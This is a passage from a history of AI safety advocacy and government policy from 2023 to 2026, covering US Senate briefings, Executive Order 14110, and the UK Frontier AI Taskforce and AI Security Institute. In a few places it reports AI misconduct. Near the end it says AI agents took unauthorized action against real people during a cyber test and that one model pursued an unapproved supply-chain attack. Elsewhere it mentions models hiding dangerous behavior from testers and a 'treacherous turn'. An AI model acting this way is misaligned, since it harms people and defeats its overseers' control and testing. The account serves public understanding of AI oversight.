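Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, worked with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to organize three briefings for the whole Senate. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*, Schumer described the first as an introduction to the current state of AI, the second as a classified session on national security and the third as a look at the future. The classified session took place on 11 July, although the four senators' later policy roadmap, the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives the impression that it came last.

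The White House held the first classified briefing devoted to AI for all senators. Reuters' *US senators to get classified White House AI briefing Tuesday* listed Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, and Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, among the speakers. They met the senators in a secure room at the Capitol. About 70 senators attended, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says*.

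What the senators heard is still secret, but Schumer wrote in a letter to colleagues beforehand that they would learn how the United States was using AI for its security and "what our adversaries are doing in AI". *Senate Convenes Second and Third AI Briefings* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, adds that the officials covered the military's offensive and defensive capabilities. Neither description mentions AGI or loss of control.

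Senators' comments afterwards were similar. SiliconANGLE's *US senators sound slightly overwhelmed at first-ever classified briefing on artificial intelligence* (2023) quoted Marco Rubio, who wanted guardrails but doubted they would work globally because another country would develop whatever the United States forbade. Mike Lee worried that regulation would stifle the technology, and Tim Kaine was concerned about personal data. Senators can't repeat classified material to reporters, so AGI may have come up in the briefing without their mentioning it. But the public evidence suggests that officials presented AI mainly as a technology for the United States to use and a risk if its rivals misused it.

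The third briefing, on 26 July, had speakers from the National Science Foundation, a national laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Afterward, Blumenthal spoke of AI's "tremendous positive benefits" and the need to invest, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer's third briefing on AI* (2023). He had chaired the hearing at which Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified the day before.

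Private briefings are even harder to assess. In May, Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting senators privately. Amodei testified that Anthropic had briefed several government officials on its biological research, and that all of them found the results "disquieting". Blumenthal also mentioned a private conversation with Amodei about how Anthropic tested its models. These remarks show that the meetings took place and that at least some concerned biology. No public document records anyone using such a meeting to tell an official when to expect AGI. The best available evidence is what participants in lower-level meetings later chose to recall.

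### Schumer asks for their "p(doom)"

In the autumn, Schumer and his three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums, closed meetings at which senators moderated discussions among outside experts. More than 150 took part. Schumer had included "guarding against doomsday scenarios" in his list of topics from the start, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. The organizers published participants' written statements, but there is no transcript of the discussions.

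AI safety organizations had some seats at the Senate forums. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, attended the October forum on innovation. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), he introduced himself as both a physicist at MIT and the head of a nonprofit. The eighth forum, on 6 December, covered long-term risks. Its participants included Bengio and Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, which was then turning toward public communication and policy. The AI researcher Andrew Ng and Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also took part, according to *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office.

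In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer set aside an hour for the risks and an hour for possible solutions. He then asked everyone present for their "p(doom)", a half-joking term from online forums where people in the field argue about AI, meaning one's personal probability that AGI would be disastrous for humanity. One participant told Axios (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023) that the moment was "kind of surreal", and that the answers varied widely and some people declined to give one. Schumer said afterwards that some of those he had expected to be most worried were less alarmed than he had thought.

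Seven years earlier, White House officials had told MIRI and others that long-term concerns should have little influence on policy. Now the Senate majority leader was asking MIRI's chief executive and a roomful of other experts for the odds of catastrophe. The request is strong evidence that the subject had become respectable, at least in private. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone was persuaded, since nobody published the numbers and a p(doom) doesn't specify what counts as doom or by when.

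Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI, and that lawmakers could not reuse the regulatory approach of the past fifty years. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* reported that attendees disagreed about whether AGI was likely in the near term. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, settled on points that most attendees could accept. The first was that AI was the "ultimate dual-use technology" and carried both immediate and long-term risks.

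The ninth and last forum, on national security, was held the same day, for the same senators who had heard that AI might escape human control. In *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, Schumer's office said the subject included "maximizing AI development to bolster America's military capabilities". Attendees told the Washington Examiner that this discussion was more straightforward than the one on doomsday and concentrated on the need to invest to keep up with China.

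### RAND and Executive Order 14110

People with security backgrounds had a more direct route into policy. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, testified to the Senate Homeland Security Committee on 8 March 2023, six days before GPT-4 came out. Amodei later cited that testimony, in which Matheny raised similar concerns about biology. That spring Matheny also recommended using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over private industry, to make companies report large computing clusters and training runs. His colleague Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official, testified in September on how the federal government should prepare for advanced technologies.

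On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which invoked the same law. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including how they protected it from theft and the results of their tests for dangerous abilities. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in about twelve days. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of that threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

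The order did not mention AGI, but its definition of a dangerous model covered systems that could help people make biological or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The last is the central worry of AI safety organizations, which the order listed alongside other security threats.

That December, Politico reported that RAND staff, including Alstott, had helped draft the order's reporting requirements, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. The article relied partly on unnamed sources, but Matheny's public recommendation makes the account plausible. It is less clear how much difference RAND made. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter had already called for tracking large pools of computing power, and Altman had proposed licensing the most capable models. An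 administration that wanted to regulate frontier AI without waiting for Congress also had few other powers to use.

The requirements were short-lived in any case. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The State Department took an interest before the Senate did. In the autumn of 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release, it commissioned a $250,000 study of the risks of advanced AI from Gladstone AI, a small company that ran AI briefings for officials. The report, published in March 2024, drew on conversations with more than 200 people in government, AI companies and research. It discussed AGI openly, compared its potential to destabilize the world with that of nuclear weapons, and warned that loss of control could threaten human extinction. Its proposals went well beyond the executive order and included a legal limit on the computing power used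 to train any model.

The State Department said that the report did not represent the government's views. It is therefore evidence of what contractors were willing to tell a security agency and of the agency's willingness to pay for it. The department must have planned the study before most officials had heard of ChatGPT, which complicates the view that the chatbot created official interest.

### The dispute over funded fellows

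By the time Biden signed the order, critics were asking who had paid for this advice. In October 2023 Politico described a network of AI policy staff whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. Much of the money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government. Horizon's fellows worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on congressional committees that were writing AI rules. Others were at RAND and CSET, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

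The critics thought the fellows would steer overworked offices toward speculative catastrophes and away from bias, fraud and other harms that people were already suffering. They also suspected a commercial motive, because licensing rules might protect the leading AI companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had made a large grant to OpenAI in 2017. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and its co-founder Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president.

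Open Philanthropy replied that it did not direct the fellows' placements or work and that Horizon was independent. Horizon said it chose fellows for their expertise and that they served their host offices' priorities. Congress has long relied on outside fellowships for technical help, and technology companies were also paying for some AI fellows.

These replies answer the charge of direct control better than the charge of influence. A funder doesn't need to instruct a fellow whose views it already shares, and Muehlhauser's 2021 advice had been to build careers in government to gain influence later. But nobody produced a case of a fellow overriding an elected official or inserting a provision against an office's wishes. The commercial motive is also hard to reconcile with these groups' requests, since strict testing and reporting rules would have applied first to OpenAI and Anthropic. The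 stronger criticism is that the public could not easily see who was paying. A lawmaker who heard the same concern from a fellow, a RAND expert and a CSET analyst might have taken them for three independent sources when all three had the same funder.

Helen Toner of CSET, who also belonged to this network, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when she was among the directors who briefly removed Altman. On 17 September 2024 she told Blumenthal's subcommittee in testimony that the biggest gap between insiders and the public concerned AGI, which many people outside the industry took for science fiction or marketing. She said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were treating it as an entirely serious goal. According to her testimony, many people inside the companies thought they might reach it in 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could take as little as one to three. Many of them also believed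 that success could, at worst, lead to human extinction.

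## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and its ties to the security services

In 2023 the British government hired people from AI safety organizations to test AI models, which the US government had not yet done. They joined a body that the government announced in April as the Foundation Model Taskforce and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. An investor chaired it, and the head of an intelligence agency sat on its advisory board.

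This was a sharp change from earlier British debate about AI regulation, which had mostly concerned bias and discrimination. DeepMind's progress had nonetheless worried some people in Britain about catastrophe since about 2012, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, an account of the country's AI policy.

### Hogarth's essay and the Downing Street meeting

The investor was Ian Hogarth, who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic and the European defense company Helsing. In April 2023, two months before he took the government job, he published the essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023) in the Financial Times. It describes a dinner in London that February at which he asked a prominent researcher how far away AGI was. (He defined AGI as a computer system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task that humans can.) The researcher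 answered that it was "possible from now onwards". Hogarth asked whether, in that case, he shouldn't be warning people.

He went home frightened, then became angry that a few private companies were making decisions that could affect everyone, with no democratic oversight. He included himself among those responsible. He also believed that many leading developers would welcome government intervention, since they admitted in private that they had found no way to slow down together.

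The essay argued that governments had a window "through 2023" to take control by regulating access to hardware, a literal version of the policy-window argument. The window would close when the big labs received the new chips they were waiting for. Hogarth expected models trained in 2024 to use up to 100 times the computing power of the largest existing ones, and nobody could predict what such models would be able to do.

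He illustrated his preferred remedy with a thought experiment called the Island, in which experts could try to build superintelligent AI only inside one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. Any other attempt would be illegal, and nothing could leave the facility until it was provably safe. He compared this to CERN, the European physics laboratory that several governments run jointly, and to the strict rules on research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also urged officials to question AI leaders under oath about their AGI timelines.

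Hogarth had an answer to the old fear of starting a race with China. He doubted that the Communist Party would let a company build something more powerful than Xi Jinping, and he thought American chip sanctions would keep Chinese developers from pulling ahead. They have not pulled ahead, but they have stayed closer than this suggests. In 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, two Chinese models were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. (The institute is what Hogarth's taskforce later became.)

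On 24 May Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei at Downing Street. According to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The three executives agreed to work with the taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. The reference to existential threats came six days before CAIS published its extinction statement.

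TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account of the meeting, based on two people with knowledge of it. They said Sunak surprised his guests by turning from the economy to the risks of AI and asking why they had signed the CAIS statement, which had not yet been published. CAIS was already collecting signatures privately, so Sunak may have seen the text early, but the sources may also have confused two conversations. TIME also reported that he got all three companies to agree to let his taskforce test their models before release.

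Hassabis separately briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). The prime minister heard about the risk of extinction directly from people building the technology, and he set up his taskforce before most AI safety organizations had any public role in Britain. Those organizations contributed by supplying the taskforce with staff and methods.

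Hogarth became chair in June and reported jointly to Sunak and the science secretary. The job covered much less than the program in his essay. He could test models but had no power over chips or over who was allowed to train which models.

### A small team and a security board

When Hogarth arrived, the science department employed about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience and had paused his PhD to join in April. On 7 September, eleven weeks after Hogarth's arrival, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its first progress report that its researchers had "over 50 years of collective experience" at the frontier of AI. Some had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft. Others came from CAIS, from Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, or from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

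Hogarth presented this as a tenfold increase or more in the state's capacity, but adding up years of experience can make a small team look stronger than it is. The count started from one doctoral student, so a single senior hire could triple it. Fifty years could mean about 17 people as junior as Rajkumar, or five people averaging ten years each. The total also depends on what counts as frontier experience, since a professor may have spent most of a long career on machine learning that has little to do with large language models.

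The progress report gave no headcount, but later figures suggest perhaps a dozen people, or fewer, in September. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) states that the institute took on 23 new researchers between October 2023 and the following February, and had just over 30 by May. A dozen specialists was still a lot more than one, and few governments had any.

Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, became research director. David Krueger, who had come up with the idea for the one-sentence extinction statement, helped plan the research. Ollie Ilott, the civil servant in charge, came from the prime minister's private office and had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Hogarth praised Ilott's "General Groves" energy, referring to the officer who ran the Manhattan Project. The compliment was odd because people in the field usually cited the bomb as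 a warning about well-meaning scientists and governments.

The advisory board had seven members at first:

| Member | Position in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | AI researcher, founder of the Mila institute in Montreal |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), formerly of OpenAI |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
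| Matt Collins | Deputy national security adviser |
| Alex van Someren | Chief scientific adviser for national security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Family doctor, chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | Sunak's joint representative for the summit, co-founder of an investment firm |

Security officials outnumbered AI researchers by three to two on the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board. The Taskforce said that several risks from frontier AI, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, "touch areas of national security". Machine learning researchers can test what a model knows about these subjects, but GCHQ and other security agencies are better placed to judge whether that knowledge would be much use to a real attacker, which the researchers may be unable to tell.

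Under the discretion norm, briefing the director of GCHQ on the power of AGI would have been close to the worst case. By September 2023 officials were already paying attention, so such a briefing could probably do little harm by alerting them. The seat held by Keast-Butler, the GCHQ director, on the board shows that Bengio and Christiano were willing to advise alongside her, but not what they told her or what GCHQ did with it.

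The Taskforce also signed up outside partners. ARC Evals, a part of Christiano's center that later became the independent evaluator METR, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for the ability to copy themselves and survive without human help. RAND contributed Christopher Mouton and Jeff Alstott, who reportedly helped draft President Biden's executive order that autumn. CAIS was to connect the Taskforce with other scientists, and Redwood Research agreed to take part. Two partners came from outside this circle: Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company that worked on AI and hacking, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designed tests of how models affect society.

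### What joining government offered

Sunak's agreement promised the Taskforce access to AI models the public had not yet seen, whereas a think tank can advise a minister using only what companies choose to publish. In June, however, Sunak described the promise only as "early or priority access", and TIME found that his staff were unsure what that meant.

The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With the weights, testers could have examined a model's internal workings and run it on secure government computers. The companies refused. They had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and if they gave the weights to one government, others would ask for them too. Officials found that they could do the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, dropped the request, and conceded in private that it had been a mistake.

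This meant working on the companies' own computers, where staff might watch. Some researchers feared that a company that knew the questions could train its model to hide dangerous behavior and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in anything classified.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the institute that succeeded the Taskforce, explained to TIME how its staff could test models for weapons knowledge without revealing secrets. They ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that can design advanced experiments for the harmless virus can also design them for the dangerous one.

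The third attraction was independence. Until then only the companies could test their unreleased models, and they had a commercial reason to release them whatever they found. The Taskforce called this marking their own homework. Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer, argued that a body that represents the public should make decisions about such risks. According to Perrigo's *Jade Leung* (2024), she had left OpenAI for the post in October 2023 and taken a big pay cut.

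The testers' independence is debatable. They didn't work for the companies, but they needed the companies' permission to test. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the labs, and that this was hard to avoid under a voluntary system. He added that the science of testing was too weak to rule out every risk, so the institute could find dangers but could not certify a model as safe. It often kept secret both its results and whether a company had acted on them. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the think tank CEPA, pointed out that the institute could not impose decisions on anyone. CEPA also traced the institute's close partnership with the American government to Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing network of five English-speaking countries. The link to the security services gave the institute standing in Washington that an outside nonprofit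 would have struggled to get.

### Charges of conflict of interest and capture

A week after the progress report, Politico published a story about "Silicon Valley doomers" and their influence on Sunak's AI plans. It linked his turn toward AI safety to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had supplied much of the field's money and many of its people. In October The Citizens, a British nonprofit that investigates data and democracy, examined each of the Taskforce's members. Byline Times published the findings in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) two days before the Bletchley Park summit.

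Some of the accusations concerned financial ties to technology companies. Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's firm, Entrepreneur First. Bengio's institute had received about $10 million from Google since 2016, and he had sold a company to ServiceNow, which does business with the British government. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and the science department did not respond when The Citizens asked whether he still had a financial interest in the company.

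The other charges concerned effective altruism. When Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised ARC, which was now a partner of the Taskforce. Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to the movement. Byline Times wrote that he had received this "personally", which is probably misleading, because grants of that size to a professor usually pay for students and computers.

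The government's rules on such interests were brief. Hogarth and the department had to identify and address any actual, potential or perceived conflict between his public duties and his personal or business interests. The Frontier AI Taskforce promised that other appointments would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy and the standard rules on jobs taken after leaving government. The department did not respond when asked what that meant in practice. This was the strongest point in the critics' favor, because a conflict policy reassures people only if they can see that it has been applied.

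The financial charges are otherwise fairly weak. The Citizens documented many ties but identified no decision that those ties had changed. The most obvious conflict was Hogarth's stake in Anthropic, which he had disclosed himself in an essay arguing that governments should turn Anthropic and its rivals into something like CERN. An investor protecting his returns would be unlikely to ask for that. The Taskforce also had no power to license anyone, which weakens The Citizens' familiar complaint that talk of doom helps large companies shut out competitors.

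The charge of ideological capture is stronger. ARC, CAIS, Redwood and RAND's AI work all received money connected with effective altruism, and people from these groups helped decide which dangers the government would look for. One innocent explanation is that in mid-2023 very few people knew how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and most of them worked either for the companies or for nonprofits with the same few funders. A government that wanted testers independent of the companies had to hire from the nonprofits. This explains the hiring, but it doesn't settle whether extreme risks should have come first. Sunak made that political choice, and people who had long held the same view were available to carry it out.

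### The summit at Bletchley Park

A week before the summit, in the speech in which he quoted the extinction statement, Sunak announced that the Taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill (2023), of the think tank Institute for Government, noted complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus" on hypothetical risks. Gill gave Sunak credit for trying, but wondered whether Britain could lead the world on AI before settling its own policy. Kamala Harris, the American vice president, had confirmed her attendance only that day.

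The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where GCHQ's forerunners broke codes during the Second World War. The United States, China and the European Union were among the 28 signatories of a declaration that AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This was weaker than a warning of extinction, and the declaration committed the signatories to no specific action. But Chinese and American officials had both agreed to it, which people who accepted the old argument about a race would not have expected.

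At the meeting, eleven countries and the leading companies, including Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety testing. Governments also commissioned a review of the scientific evidence, modeled on the UN's climate panel and chaired by Bengio, with the new institute as secretariat.

Gill had suggested that the gamble would have succeeded if, three years on, Britain was at the forefront of an international network of this sort. That has partly happened. Ten countries or blocs had similar institutes within a year, and both their network and Bengio's panel were still meeting in 2026. This does not establish whether any of these efforts restrained AI developers.

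### From safety to security

The institute grew quickly. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* that it had tested 16 models. Some tests were automated and used hundreds of questions, and in others specialists probed the model by hand. In trials similar to those used for drugs, novices or students attempted a potentially harmful task with and without AI so that researchers could measure how much it helped. By late 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

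Labour had won the 2024 election, and its ministers wanted AI to bring economic growth. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now called the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, and with the Home Office on crime.

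Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", as quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute was more worried that the government was moving toward using frontier AI in defense, where the models' weaknesses could endanger national security.

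Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. The membership of the 2023 board supports Hogarth's claim, at least about the emphasis. The institute also continued to work on loss of control after it was renamed. In a written statement ten days later, published by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle's department cited Bengio's report on the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves". Since then the AI Security Institute has built tests of whether AI can replicate itself and has helped to fund 60 projects on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. But it dropped its attention to bias, which Sunak had included in the institute's remit when he announced it.

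The press release that renamed the institute also announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic to use AI in public services and the economy. This was a more awkward change than the new name, because the government was now courting as a business partner a company whose models its institute tested. The institute also still depended on goodwill. Ilott and Leung had welcomed the government's plan to give it a basis in law, as a step toward the power and independence it needed. But in October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) still described it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

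In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber test. It later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unapproved attack on the software supply chain.

The people who built the Taskforce have moved closer to the prime minister. In July 2026, Andy Burnham's government set up a separate AI Taskforce at the center of government, under Lord Vallance (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). Ilott now runs it (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). Leung, who had also been the prime minister's AI adviser, became the new taskforce's security adviser and the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

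On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from its hardest simulated company network. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while an older model failed every time. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, had reviewed the network's design. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stressed that testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same performance. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had tested a pre-release version of that model in mid-November, with the kind of access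 Sunak asked for in 2023. OpenAI had been selling the model for about two weeks when the institute published the results.

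## The reasons the organizations gave in their own documents

The people who turned to governments in 2023 explained themselves mostly in blog posts, strategy statements and forum comments, written for readers who already worried about AI. MIRI published two strategy documents, in January and May 2024. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy described their own choices during 2023, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute looked back on the pause letter in an interview that September. In October, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company in London, accused much of the field of lying about what it believed. These writers and a few others gave six reasons for speaking openly:

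| Reason | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| AGI was already salient, or soon would be | CAIS, Hendrycks, MIRI |
| A policy window had opened and might close | Akash Wasil, Stuart Russell |
| Silence left the framing to AI companies | Tegmark, Leahy and Alfour |
| Technical safety work would not finish in time | MIRI |
| People owe the public candor, whatever its effect | Leahy and Alfour |
| Officials and others had begun asking for proposals | Muehlhauser, Wasil |

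Explanations like these show what an organization wanted readers to think it believed. They are weaker evidence of why it acted, especially when the author knows that speaking out went well and can leave out any motive that now looks foolish. Some of the organizations also needed money. MIRI's second document announced its first fundraiser in five years, and Hendrycks mentioned that CAIS was raising funds to hire a writer. Unflattering admissions and what the same people wrote before 2023 are useful checks on these explanations.

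### MIRI loses hope in finishing the research

MIRI had publicly changed its mind before. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave up that assumption around 2003, and MIRI turned to making such a machine safe. It spoke mainly to technical people who might help. In December 2020 it reported that the research program it had begun three years earlier had largely failed.

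In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024, MIRI said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the main goal was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. He gave three reasons. First, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, and suggested that somebody could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. Second, the public and policymakers had been surprisingly receptive to arguments about extinction. Third, the Overton window, the range of views people can voice in politics without being dismissed, had shifted, even among machine learning researchers.

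Bourgon's evidence for the second point included Yudkowsky's TIME article, which was the magazine's most-visited web page for a week. For the third, he cited the CAIS statement and public warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was also present when Chuck Schumer asked for everyone's p(doom), and wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

The warm reception can't explain how MIRI's outreach began, though. Yudkowsky gave a long interview to the podcast Bankless in February 2023 and published the TIME article in March, and MIRI then cited the response to both as grounds for doing more. Its pessimism about research is older and better documented, so MIRI did not invent this reason after finding an audience. Yudkowsky had called the situation "incredibly grim" in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and the report of a failed research program came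 even earlier.

Bourgon also wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. An organization trying only to impress donors would probably have claimed better odds. If governments would not agree to a halt, Bourgon wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later. This work might prove useful if a smaller AI disaster alarmed officials.

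What MIRI meant by "in time" depends on how soon it expected AGI. In a fall 2023 poll, most of its researchers gave forecasts, with a median of nine years and a mean of 14.6. One forecast of 52 years pulled up the mean.

Several readers disputed the premise. One argued that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the core problem, many with similar backgrounds, so the lack of progress was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. The same reader noted that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein found that they had been asking the wrong question. Another reader feared that if alignment research appeared to advance in the next few years, MIRI would lose the credibility it needed to warn about anything else. A defender of the strategy replied that MIRI should say what it believed and accept the loss of credibility if it turned out to be wrong,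 but conceded that without the premise he would be much less keen on government intervention.

MIRI also published a dissent from one of its staff, Lisa Thiergart, in a footnote. She agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to work on technical questions that regulators would have to answer, such as how to write safety standards and which measurements to base them on. She thought well-grounded technical arguments aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision makers at the AI labs were more useful than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She expected more from influencing the labs and building an academic consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years.

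Bourgon's colleague Thiergart disagreed mostly about whom to persuade and with what evidence. She did not propose going back to silence. The footnote also shows that the new strategy did not follow automatically from the facts Bourgon listed, since she accepted many of them but would have spent the money differently.

Neither of MIRI's documents discusses the old fear of starting a race between states. MIRI wanted officials to understand that building misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, and a government that fully believed this would have no reason to race. But many officials might believe only that such AI would be powerful, which would give them a reason to race.

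### Attention before and after ChatGPT

*Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, asked why nobody had prepared plans for convincing the wider world. Hendrycks replied that in 2022 he had expected a flood of interest in AI, partly because of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects that he had helped create. He thought that once models passed a certain score on it, Google would start to see them as a threat to its search engine, and that this would happen in 2023. His other reason was that well-connected guests at a rich person's party, held before ChatGPT came out, were becoming much more anxious about AI.

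He cut back his technical work and turned to outreach. CAIS ran a competition for persuasive arguments about AI risk, and he wrote a guide to the subject for machine learning researchers. He also began a textbook and a long overview of catastrophic risks. In another paper, he argued that natural selection would favor AIs over humans. He wrote that this scenario polled much better than stories of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough not to. He finished that paper months before GPT-4 came out and held it back to release it at the same time.

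Readers can check most of this against dated publications, so the account of how he spent 2022 is fairly reliable. The forecast is harder to credit, because he described it after it had come true, and someone who had acted on the same forecast and been wrong would have had little reason to post about it. A conversation at a party is also weak evidence on which to change careers. Still, at least one organization was preparing for public attention before ChatGPT, so the chatbot's release can't fully explain the turn.

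Other replies to the same question defended the lack of preparation. One commenter wrote that before 2023 the economy and health care mattered vastly more to the average person than AGI, and that any outreach plan would have become outdated every couple of years. A researcher at an AI lab had expected the subject to become mainstream gradually, with the field asking for more as more people were convinced. If he had known how suddenly it would happen, he would have wanted some "huge asks" ready.

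In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety introduced its extinction statement by observing that journalists, policymakers and the public were increasingly discussing AI's risks. In a dialogue with hath that December, Wasil said that Congress was unusually open-minded, but that it was unclear how long this would last because the parties might come to take opposite sides on AI.

People have continued to see windows of opportunity since then. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum post from 2026, argues that Anthropic's model Fable 5 had opened "a brief window of attention" and urges readers to use it. Its author runs a think tank that does this kind of work, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. Perhaps every striking new model does open a window. If so, a missed opportunity in 2023 mattered less than it seemed, and the idea of a window explains less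 about why the organizations moved when they did. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, was preparing for a future window. According to *Shift resources to advocacy now*, its strategy was to draft legislation, talk to people about it and have it ready for a crisis.

In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) disputed that AGI was ever prominent in officials' minds. He wrote that most policymakers and members of the public had not heard of AGI or extinction risk, while policy groups behaved as though people had heard the case and needed persuading. He designed a program for taking the warning directly to lawmakers, so he has a stake in this claim. If he is right, officials in 2023 were mostly paying attention to chatbots. That would make it more useful to tell them about AGI, but it would also weaken the defense that telling them could do no harm because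 they already knew.

### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

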